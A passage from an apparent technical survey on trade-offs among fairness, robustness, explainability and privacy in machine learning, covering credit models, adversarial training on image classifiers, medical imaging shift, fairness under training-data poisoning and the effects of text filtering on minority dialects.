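| Short credit history, irregular income | 60% | 100 | 200 |

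The lender has money for 650 loans and chooses at random among people with the same score. The simple model looks only at credit history:

| Model | Loans to group D | Average chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history only | 200 | 91.1% |
| Also moves people in group D with short histories and steady incomes to the front | 235 | 91.3% |
| Moves people in both groups with short histories and steady incomes to the front | 204 | 91.8% |
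| Uses both features fully | 190 | 94.3% |

The second model improves on the first in both respects, as the theorem guarantees, and would do so for nearly any number of loans. But it uses group membership, which the theorem allows but ECOA forbids. The third model treats the groups alike and still improves both measures here. But with 800 loans, it would approve only 250 people from group D, compared with 283 under the simple model. The most complex model is the most efficient and lends least to group D. The theorem shows that a better model exists, but not that a lender may legally use it or that adding complexity will usually make lending fairer.

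A lender also has to check whether the conditions of Rudin's argument hold. A simple model that matches a complex one in overall accuracy could still be less fair. However, an interpretable model need not be simple in the theorem's sense. An additive model like Amsterdam's can use every feature and give almost every applicant a different score.

Evidence from mortgages supports neither side completely. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default. Machine learning predicted default better, which contradicts a strong reading of Rudin, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change. The FinRegLab tests do not settle the question either, because they compared tools for explaining models after training and did not assess the value of models that are interpretable from the start.

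### Evidence of changed decisions

Most of this research concerns hypothetical loans. FinRegLab used historical records, Fuster and colleagues simulated a market, and the Upstart monitorship ended without agreement on an alternative model. None of the three followed refused applicants to see whether better reasons for refusal helped them obtain credit later.

Enforcement cases provide some evidence that lenders change their rules. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its automated decisions had put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. The settlement also requires the company to test its models. This requirement changes the company's procedures, but it does not establish how many more people now get loans or how much more the company loses to defaults.

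Outsiders will find such effects harder to measure, at least in small-business lending. A May 2026 CFPB rule dropped plans to collect data on prices and reasons for refusal in that market, as the agency's page on Regulation B explains.

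## Experiments on making image classifiers robust

Image classifiers are easier to study than credit models because researchers know the correct label of every test picture. They can therefore change one part of the training and measure what improves and what gets worse. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs divided equally among ten classes, such as cats, ships and cars.

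Experiments often report both ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each image slightly. Making a model robust has usually lowered its ordinary accuracy, more for some classes of image than for others. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable.

### Training against the worst case

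Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each training picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Bigr]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over pictures *x* and their labels *y*. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the developer alternates between attack and defence:

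1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a little random noise to each.
2. For every pixel, calculate whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, then start again with the next batch.

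On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at 120 and moves by 1.6 at a time can reach its limit of 128 in five moves, and step 3 then keeps it there. The developer must repeat the attack for each batch because the changes that fooled the previous version of the model may not fool the new one.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the effect of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A network trained without it classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly, but none of the images altered by an attacker. With adversarial training, accuracy was 83.5% on unaltered images and 43.5% on altered ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, adversarial training is worthwhile only when an attacker alters more than about one image in five. This threshold is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an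 ordinary mistake.

Newer robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures than earlier ones, but the loss has not disappeared. The robust CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 82–94% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 27–64% under attack, while an ordinary reference model reaches 99.4% on unaltered pictures. The robust models also score substantially lower on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design. But for attacks limited by their total size over all pixels, some robust models match the reference model, so the loss also depends on which attacks the developer wants to resist.

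### A proof that the loss can be unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some kinds of data, no method can make a classifier robust without losing accuracy. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, say 95%. Each of *d* weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η times the label.

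Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot reverse the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A model that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

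The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ (here δ is the error rate, not the attacker's change), and the attacker may shift each feature by at least 2η, then:

$$\text{Robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To see why, take 10,000 examples, *p* = 95%, and a classifier with 99% accuracy. The strong feature has the wrong sign in 500 of the examples. The classifier makes at most 100 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of those 500 cases, or 20%.

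The attacker then makes the weak features point to the wrong label in the other 9,500 examples. Each of them now looks just like one of the 500, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier gets them right only when it follows the strong feature, which it does at most 20% of the time, so it gets at most 1,900 right. In the attacked versions of the original 500, all the features point to the wrong label, and a classifier that has already made its 100 mistakes gets none of them right. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%.

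| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More training data would not raise these limits, because they follow from how the features relate to the label. It is still unclear whether photographs resemble this example.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues argued that standard image collections do not resemble it. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair of training pictures with different labels:

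| Collection | Usual limit on the attack | Closest pair from different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two collections leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack limit, so attacks could not turn two pictures from different classes into the same picture.

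They then proved that such separation allows a classifier to be perfectly accurate and robust at once. Suppose the classes are at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. An attacker who moves a picture by less than *r* leaves it within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply here because their classes overlap, since the bell curves in their model extend indefinitely and its strong feature is sometimes wrong.

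This reply relies on a perfect classifier that knows every picture that could belong to each class, but a real developer has only a sample. With thousands of pixels, almost any two unrelated photographs differ greatly somewhere, even if both show cats. A new photograph of a cat may therefore be closer to one of the developer's dog pictures than to any of the cat pictures. The separation between classes shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 training pictures.

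The experiments suggest that the main difficulty is finding a robust solution. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training pictures but only 43.5% on new ones. It could represent a robust solution for the pictures it had seen, but that solution did not generalise. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy, although a related training method improved on both measures. At least some of the loss was therefore avoidable, but even the improved models were still much less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

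Later researchers have mostly studied when the conflict exists rather than whether it does. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that for very flexible classifiers the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as ε does. They measured accuracy by the distance between the robust classifier's decision boundary and the best possible one, and found that this distance grows at most in proportion to ε or √ε, depending on how smooth the best boundary is.

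*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a contrasting result for a more restricted type of model. Except in one special case, adversarial training lowers the model's ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The two results are compatible because a restricted model may be unable to form a decision boundary that meets the demands of both ordinary accuracy and robustness.

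*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that its method achieves a higher average of ordinary and robust accuracy than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. The ranking depends on weighting the two accuracies equally, which suits a system if attackers are likely to alter about half its images.

### Some classes lose more than others

An average can also hide who bears the loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the error rates of CIFAR-10 classes before and after adversarial training:

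| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Unaltered pictures, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Attacked pictures, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Cats lost the most accuracy on unaltered pictures and gained the least protection. Every class has the same number of pictures, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain this. On unaltered pictures, the gap between the error rates for cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. Whether the treatment of cats became less fair therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap or the ratio, as with police face searches.

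The gap might simply have grown because all errors grew. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues analysed two classes whose features follow bell curves of different widths. Suppose an easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class is centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best dividing line for unaltered examples is at −0.34. If an attacker can move every example by 0.5, the best line is at −0.08, closer to the hard class:

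| Training goal | Easy class, error on unaltered examples | Hard class, error on unaltered examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% |

The average barely changes, but the gap grows from about 7 to 12 points. The attacker's shift is half a standard deviation for the easy class and only a quarter for the hard one. Moving the decision boundary away from the tightly packed easy class therefore prevents more successful attacks on that class than it allows on the hard one. Training that minimises total robust error will move the boundary this way unless the developer adds a constraint to prevent it.

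Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, starts from a robust model and repeatedly checks each class. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set limit, training gives that class more weight or defends it against larger attacks. The next table compares ordinary adversarial training with the version that does both:

| Error rate | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | SVHN before | SVHN after |
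|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, unaltered pictures | 15.5% | 17.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Worst class, unaltered pictures | 33.8% | 26.8% | 19.8% | 12.8% |
| Average, attacked pictures | 56.4% | 52.7% | 46.4% | 43.9% |
| Worst class, attacked pictures | 82.7% | 69.5% | 73.7% | 64.0% |

On SVHN, the method lowered all four error rates, so the original model was not on the Pareto frontier. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.5 points. The worst class's error rate on these pictures was still 9.8 points above the average, although the target was at most five.

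Several later papers pursue the same goal. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train against the worst mixture of classes as well as the worst change to each picture. They report repairing an unfair robust model in two passes through the data without lowering its overall accuracy on clean or attacked pictures. Two papers from 2025, *FERD* and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, deal with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger robust one and can inherit its poor accuracy on some classes.

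The pattern has persisted. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 published robust models and estimated, for each class, the average size of change that a model can provably withstand. Cats were the least protected class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. The models were trained with many different methods, which supports the view that some classes are intrinsically harder, though all 17 were trained on the same dataset.

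Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models tend to be less equal, but this depends on how inequality is measured. In their results, class scores range from 0.047 to 0.158 for one of the least robust models and from 0.335 to 0.654 for the most robust one. The gap between the best and worst class is nearly three times as large in the most robust model, but the ratio between them falls from 3.4 to 2.0, and the worst class's score is seven times as high. A small gap may only mean that no class is well protected, because scores that are all near zero cannot differ much.

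### Why a class is not a social group

A class such as "cat" is the answer the model should give, while a person's sex or ethnicity is a fact about them that can accompany any answer. Suppose a medical model is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. It has no gap between classes, but within each class it could still be right for 95% of men and 85% of women. Giving "sick" more weight in training would not address the gap between men and women. Developers also often lack data on group membership, whereas every training set contains the classes.

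Evidence about classes is therefore weak evidence about discrimination. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested real groups, using 45,222 census records instead of pictures. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without seeing the person's sex. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. One version of adversarial training also had a limit on the difference between the average scores of men and women. These are the results for a small neural network:

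| Training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Selection-rate gap, unaltered | Selection-rate gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial with fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy for high earners and for everyone else. The selection rate, here the share of people the model labelled as high earners, was higher for men throughout. Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening this gap but hardly affected the existing gap, though it did affect the gaps between CIFAR-10 classes. The fairness limit nearly halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by about three points.

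The limit also reversed a different gap. On unaltered records, the model without the limit recognised male high earners 8.7 points more often than female ones. With the limit, it recognised female high earners 8.7 points more often. The selection rate fell by 6.4 points for men and rose by only 1.8 points for women, which is another case of levelling down.

The attack used in training took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a field by at most 0.1, a third of the nominal limit. Stronger training might have had a larger effect on the groups. The researchers also did only three runs and did not test the fairness limit without adversarial training, so the three-point drop may have little to do with robustness. An earlier study that Rivas co-wrote with Korn Sooksatra found that adversarial training increased one measure of unfairness on the same records. The effect on social groups may therefore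 vary with the metric and the training procedure.

### Robust models and clearer explanations

Adversarial training can also make image classifiers easier to interpret, although its designers did not aim for this. Tsipras and colleagues coloured each pixel of a picture by how strongly changing it would affect the loss. The colours looked like random noise for ordinary models but followed the edges of the object for robust ones. When they allowed much larger changes than in training, attacks on ordinary models still produced noisy versions of the original picture, while attacks on robust models produced pictures that often resembled the class the model now predicted.

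This is probably because a robust model cannot rely on faint patterns that a small change would erase, so it has to use larger shapes, which people notice too. The robust model itself is easier to explain. Its pixel map does not have higher fidelity, because these maps are exact calculations for both kinds of model. The researchers mainly judged pictures by eye and described the work as exploratory. Their evidence does not establish that the maps help anyone predict or correct a model's mistakes.

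### Fairness at one hospital and the next

When a hospital buys a model developed at another hospital, the patients, equipment and staff habits all change at once. Unlike in adversarial experiments, no attacker picks the worst case. Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of distribution shift in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024).

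The experiments used six chest X-ray datasets from different countries (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH, SIIM, PadChest and VinDr), as well as images of skin and the retina. The chest X-ray models detected conditions such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, or classified an X-ray as having no finding. For a disease, the fairness measure was the gap between groups in the share of sick patients whose disease the model missed. For "no finding", it was the gap in false positive rates, since a false positive means telling a sick person that nothing is wrong. The groups were defined by age, sex, race, and the combination of sex and race.

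The researchers trained models in the ordinary way and with several fairness methods. Some methods gave more weight to groups with high error rates, and others tried to remove information about group membership from the model's internal representation of the X-ray. These methods could nearly close the gaps between groups on new patients from the training collection, often with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers tested the same models on the other collections, those that had been more accurate on the training collection tended to remain so, but the fairer models were not consistently fairer on the new data.

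An invented example shows how a fairness correction can fail at a new hospital. At hospital A, staff often X-ray older patients in bed with a portable machine, which takes blurrier pictures, so the model misses 31% of sick older patients but 20% of sick younger ones. A fairness method trains the model to raise the score of anyone whose X-ray looks like an older person's, until it misses 20% of both groups. Hospital B has no portable machines, so its older patients' X-rays are as sharp as anyone's. The model still raises their scores, so it misses 12% of sick older patients and 20% of sick younger ones, a reversal of the original bias like the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

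The models whose fairness transferred best were usually those that encoded the least demographic information. To measure this, the researchers trained a second model to predict a patient's age, sex or race from the finished model's internal representation. Poor predictions indicated that the representation contained little demographic information. A hospital with no outside data can run this test to help choose among models of similar accuracy. However, the pattern did not always hold, and a low score does not replace a test on the new hospital's own patients. Choosing a model that encodes little demographic information can also reduce accuracy where age or sex is medically relevant.

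Newer work tries to improve the data as well as the training. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which adding computer-generated pictures improved fairness for tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin. One approved skin cancer model was trained mostly on pictures of men but showed no significant difference between the sexes on a balanced test, perhaps because its training set was so large. Researchers have still given less attention to fairness under everyday changes than to deliberate attacks. *FairSAM* (2025) presents a training method for blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, and notes that few methods address both fairness and such corruption.

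### Scoring one model on several requirements

Most of these studies improve one property and measure one or two others. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, measured fairness, explainability, privacy, robustness and accuracy together. They changed the training of models that classify faces as male or female, and tested them on four collections:

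| Change to training | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Alignment | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
| Fairness methods | Fairness, for the most biased models only | Fairness, explainability and robustness of the other models |
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures) | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

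The first row again links explainability with robustness. The second row is a reason not to apply fairness methods by default, because they made models that were already reasonably balanced less fair. Data augmentation had the best overall results and raised both robustness and accuracy. The effect of differential privacy on robustness varied.

A table like this can show side effects that a study of two properties would miss. But each row describes particular methods and settings, and all four collections concern the same task, so the table cannot show whether those side effects are unavoidable.

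### Are conflicts caused by incompatible demands for stability?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a single explanation for such results. They describe each requirement as a demand for invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour should stay the same when something else changes. For robustness, that is the environment, such as the hospital; for fairness, a protected attribute; and for privacy, whether one person's record was in the training data. An explainable model should ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. But a model can gain accuracy by using any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that the other requirements forbid.

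On this view, trade-offs are "not incidental", and developers make them worse by suppressing all patterns of a certain kind. For example, a fairness method that removes everything related to age also removes medical test results that vary with age. The proposed solution is a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. A developer could use it to block the unfair paths from age to the prediction and leave the medical ones open.

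In one experiment, researchers simulated 6,000 patients and predicted which of them would return to hospital within 30 days. Age affected the outcome in three ways. The researchers considered its effect through laboratory results legitimate, but not its effect through type of insurance or its direct effect. Of the five methods they compared, the model that followed the causal graph scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability, using only laboratory results and the hospital. A method with partial causal knowledge and data from more hospitals performed best at a hospital that was not in any model's training data.

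The simulation is weaker evidence than these results suggest. It measured fairness by how much predictions changed with insurance type, and explainability by the share of variation due to laboratory results and hospital. The causal model used only laboratory results and hospital, so it had to score perfectly on both measures. It was also the only one of the five models that received the hospital directly as an input. Insurance affects readmission in the simulation's equations, so leaving it out discards useful information. The paper calls the simulation a stylised proof of concept and acknowledges that it covers only one invented set of equations.

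The image experiments are a harder test of the argument. The argument fits the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues well, because accuracy in the theorem's setting depends on the weak features and robustness requires ignoring changes in them. But a causal graph would not resolve that conflict, because the weak features are real signs of the label. A model that ignores them loses about five points of accuracy, regardless of what the developer knows about causes.

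The gaps between classes partly fit this explanation. Ordinary adversarial training applies the same stability requirement to every class, and defending hard classes against larger attacks is one way to make that requirement selective. Xu and colleagues did this by measuring errors, without a causal graph. The hospital study provides the best support. Models that relied less on demographic information often stayed fairer elsewhere, which suggests that the same unstable shortcuts were harming both fairness and robustness.

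CIFAR-10 is the clearest example of a conflict between requirements that may be compatible. If Yang and colleagues are right, its classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, but robust training still lowers accuracy because the resulting model generalises poorly. Dropout and data augmentation reduced such losses without changing the requirements. Some conflicts therefore come from incompatible requirements, and others from limited data or imperfect training methods.

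The proposed remedy is also hard to apply to images. Nobody has a causal graph for the pixels of an X-ray, and Binkyte and colleagues accept that a wrong graph can enforce the wrong kind of stability. They suggest instead training on data from many environments, so that the model learns which patterns persist. This works only if the misleading patterns vary between environments. If every hospital in the training data used portable machines for its older patients, the blur in those images would look like a stable sign of age.

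## Poisoned and filtered training data

Adversarial training protects a finished model against altered inputs, but an attacker may corrupt the training data instead. Small groups are the easiest to attack this way because they have few genuine records to outweigh the false ones. Defences that filter out suspicious records can also harm these groups, since an unusual but genuine record may look like an attack.

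### Why small groups are vulnerable

Suppose a lender has 10,000 past applications, of which 500 (5%) come from group B and the rest from group A. An attacker controls 200 records, or 2% of the data. These are equal in number to 40% of group B's records but only about 2% of group A's.

If the attacker replaces 200 records chosen at random and labels all the replacements as group B, about 490 genuine records from B remain. The lender now sees 690, of which 29% are false. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give the general limit. If the attacker controls a share α of the data and a group's true share is *r*, the attacker can change the group's measured selection rate by at most:

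$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}$$

A fairness rule can spread this error to genuine applicants in either group. Suppose a model approves 30% of each group, and all the false records describe people it would approve. Group B's measured approval rate is then 347 out of 690, or 50%, so a model that treats the groups equally seems to favour B. A lender that has to equalise the measured rates could raise group A's rate to 50%, which would change about 1,900 decisions in response to 200 false records. It could instead reject 40% of the approved people in group B at random. This would lower the group's measured rate to 30%, but it would also lower the rate for genuine members from 30% to 18%.

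### A limit on learning from corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that no learning method can always avoid such damage. They assume that:

- the model makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups, and the learning method must choose it from a fixed set of classifiers;
- each record has the same independent chance α, below 50%, of falling under the attacker's control, and the attacker can replace those records with anything;
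- the attacker knows the clean data and the learning method, while the learning method has only the corrupted data.

Let *P*₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and *P*₁ the larger group's. There is a finite set of classifiers for which every learning method has a bad case. In that case, with a probability of at least one half, the method chooses a classifier that is worse than another in the set by at least these amounts:

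$$\text{Extra error} \ge \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\ 2P_0P_1\right\}$$

$$\text{Extra gap in selection rates} \ge \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

With α = 2% and *P*₀ = 5%, the error is at least two percentage points higher and the gap at least 21 points wider. Both are measured on the true population, and collecting more data of the same quality does not help.

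The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of applicant, X and Y, each about 1% of the total. In the first population, X applicants belong to the small group and deserve approval, while Y applicants belong to the large group and do not. In the second, X and Y are swapped. A classifier that approves X and rejects Y is right for the first population, and one that does the opposite is right for the second. For each genuine X or Y record, the attacker adds a false one with the opposite group and label. Both populations then produce the same data, so the learning method has no basis for choosing between the two classifiers.

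This example is artificial. Even the right classifier has a gap of about 79 points between the groups, because nearly everyone in the large group deserves approval and few people in the small group do. The theorem shows that a developer cannot rule out serious damage from 2% corruption, but it does not show that such damage is usual. Konstantinov and Lampert also describe learning methods that, given enough data, keep the damage within a constant multiple of these limits.

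A second theorem shows that the attacker can sometimes make the method choose a classifier with the best possible accuracy but a gap that is wider than necessary by α/(2*P*₀), or 20 points in this example. Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal this. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments on four types of model, in which poisoning made the models less fair while maintaining overall performance.

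Rules that compare only qualified people are even more fragile. If one in five members of group B would repay, the relevant records are 1% of the data, and the attacker has twice as many. The theorem for equal true positive rates then allows the extra gap to reach 100 points.

### Adding randomness to the classifier

Blum and colleagues reply that the learning method can do better if it is allowed to use randomness. Their classifier usually gives the same output as an ordinary one, but with some probability it decides by a weighted coin toss, regardless of the applicant's details. The probability and the weighting can differ between groups.

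The lender in the example did something similar when it rejected some of group B's approved applicants at random. That changed only about 59 decisions on genuine applicants, or 0.6% of all records. A smaller group may need a larger correction, but it affects fewer people, so the total loss of accuracy stays roughly proportional to α.

The loss depends on the fairness rule:

| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Worst-case extra error |
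|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | Proportional to √α |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | Does not shrink with α |
| Predictive parity | False discovery rates | Does not shrink with α |

With 2% corruption, α is 0.02 and √α is about 0.14. The actual losses also depend on constants that the table leaves out. The loss for demographic parity grows no faster than it would without any fairness rule, and no method can improve on the √α rate for equal opportunity.

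Equal opportunity is harder because the attacker can make a true positive rate of 95% in a small group look like 100%. To undo this, the learning method would have to identify the false records, which Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. Raising the other group's rate to 100% may be easier, but the lender might then have to approve many people who will not repay. Under predictive parity, an attacker with as many records as the small group can contradict every genuine one. Predictions for that group then become no better than a coin toss, and the rule requires predictions for everyone else to be just as inaccurate.

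Konstantinov and Lampert measure fairness on the true population, while Blum and colleagues require the classifier to be fair on the corrupted data. The lender's randomised model meets the second requirement because its approval rate on the corrupted data is 30% in both groups, but it actually approves only 18% of group B. Randomness therefore protects overall accuracy better than it protects the small group. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the information about that group may be "almost entirely washed out".

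Randomness can also give two identical applicants different answers, and a US lender that must give specific reasons for a refusal could hardly cite a random draw as one.

Newer theory is more encouraging about combining robustness with fairness. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomised classifiers can halve the best guaranteed error under this kind of attack, from about 2% to 1% when α is 2%. Such classifiers can be built from predictors that satisfy calibration and multiaccuracy, which are also fairness conditions. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies, while multiaccuracy requires that errors not lean in one direction for any of a chosen set of groups. But the result concerns overall error, so it does not guarantee fair decisions for a poisoned group.

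The first theorem means that developers cannot certify a model as fair by testing it on a single dataset of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that strict data collection may be necessary, and note that even a small trusted dataset can help. The results of Blum and colleagues are a reason to consider security when choosing a fairness metric, since equalising false discovery rates, for example, gives an attacker far more influence than equalising selection rates.

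### Removing suspicious records

A common defence is data sanitisation, which removes suspected false records before or during training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes simple versions that delete outliers, such as records too far from the centre of their class. Distance from the centre is a poor guide to whether a record is genuine, because genuine records of people from a small group may also be far from it.

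Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the side effects. One experiment used photographs of faces from a collection called CelebA, which the model had to classify as blond or not blond. Blond men were the smallest group. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training pictures and applied EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes pictures whose effect on training is unlike that of the others. They compared the ordinary defence with versions that never removed pictures from the smallest group or removed them as early as possible:

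| Treatment of the smallest group | Accuracy for the worst group | Overall accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never removed | 54.8% | 93.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary defence | 40.5% | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Removed as early as possible | 34.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |

The ordinary defence lowered the worst group's accuracy by 14 points, a drop that did not show in the overall figure. Removing the genuine pictures added almost no security, since the attack failed in all three versions. The loss was therefore avoidable in principle, but only because the researchers knew which pictures were genuine. In a second collection, of birds, the losses were between three and seven points, but these are less certain because the results varied considerably over only three runs.

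Methods that help small groups can also amplify poisoned data. One of them trains a first model, finds the pictures it gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round. On CelebA it selected 96.7% of the smallest group's pictures and 99.9% of the poisoned ones. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from giving the poisoned pictures extra weight. Combining this kind of method with a poisoning defence did not resolve the conflict. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, poisoned records are harder for a model to learn than genuine minority ones, so a method that selects difficult records will select the poisoned ones first.

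The groups in these experiments were combinations of a label and another visible feature, so the percentages may not carry over to loan applicants. The cause probably applies to them too, because both kinds of method single out rare or difficult records without determining why they are rare.

Developers could use more information to distinguish poisoned records from genuine records of small groups. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes removing suspected records from one subgroup at a time and checking each retrained model on clean data. Some newer defences also compare training records with a small trusted set. But if a group makes up 1% of the population, a random trusted set of 200 records will contain about two from that group. The developer would have to deliberately collect and verify more records from small groups.

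### Filtering text for language models

Developers of language models remove large amounts of training text, usually to keep out offensive or low-quality material rather than to defend against tampering. This filtering can also discard genuine material from small groups.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had removed every page containing any word on a blocklist. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. When a sample of the removed pages was grouped by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, law or politics.

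The percentages are approximate because a separate model, trained on tweets, estimated the dialects. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained after the blocklist was applied, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before, so the blocklist was not the main reason it was scarce.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used several methods to reduce GPT-2's offensive output, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned minority identities. Human judges also found that the methods reduced the quality of GPT-2's writing more when the prompt was in African American English.

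The researchers blamed the labels used to train the methods to recognize offensive language. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often misjudge it, and much genuine abuse mentions minorities because it targets them. A method trained on such labels can therefore treat the dialect or a mention of a minority as a sign of abuse.

More recent work shows that the direction of the effect depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned identifiable people. These are the shares of mentions that four of them removed:

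| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
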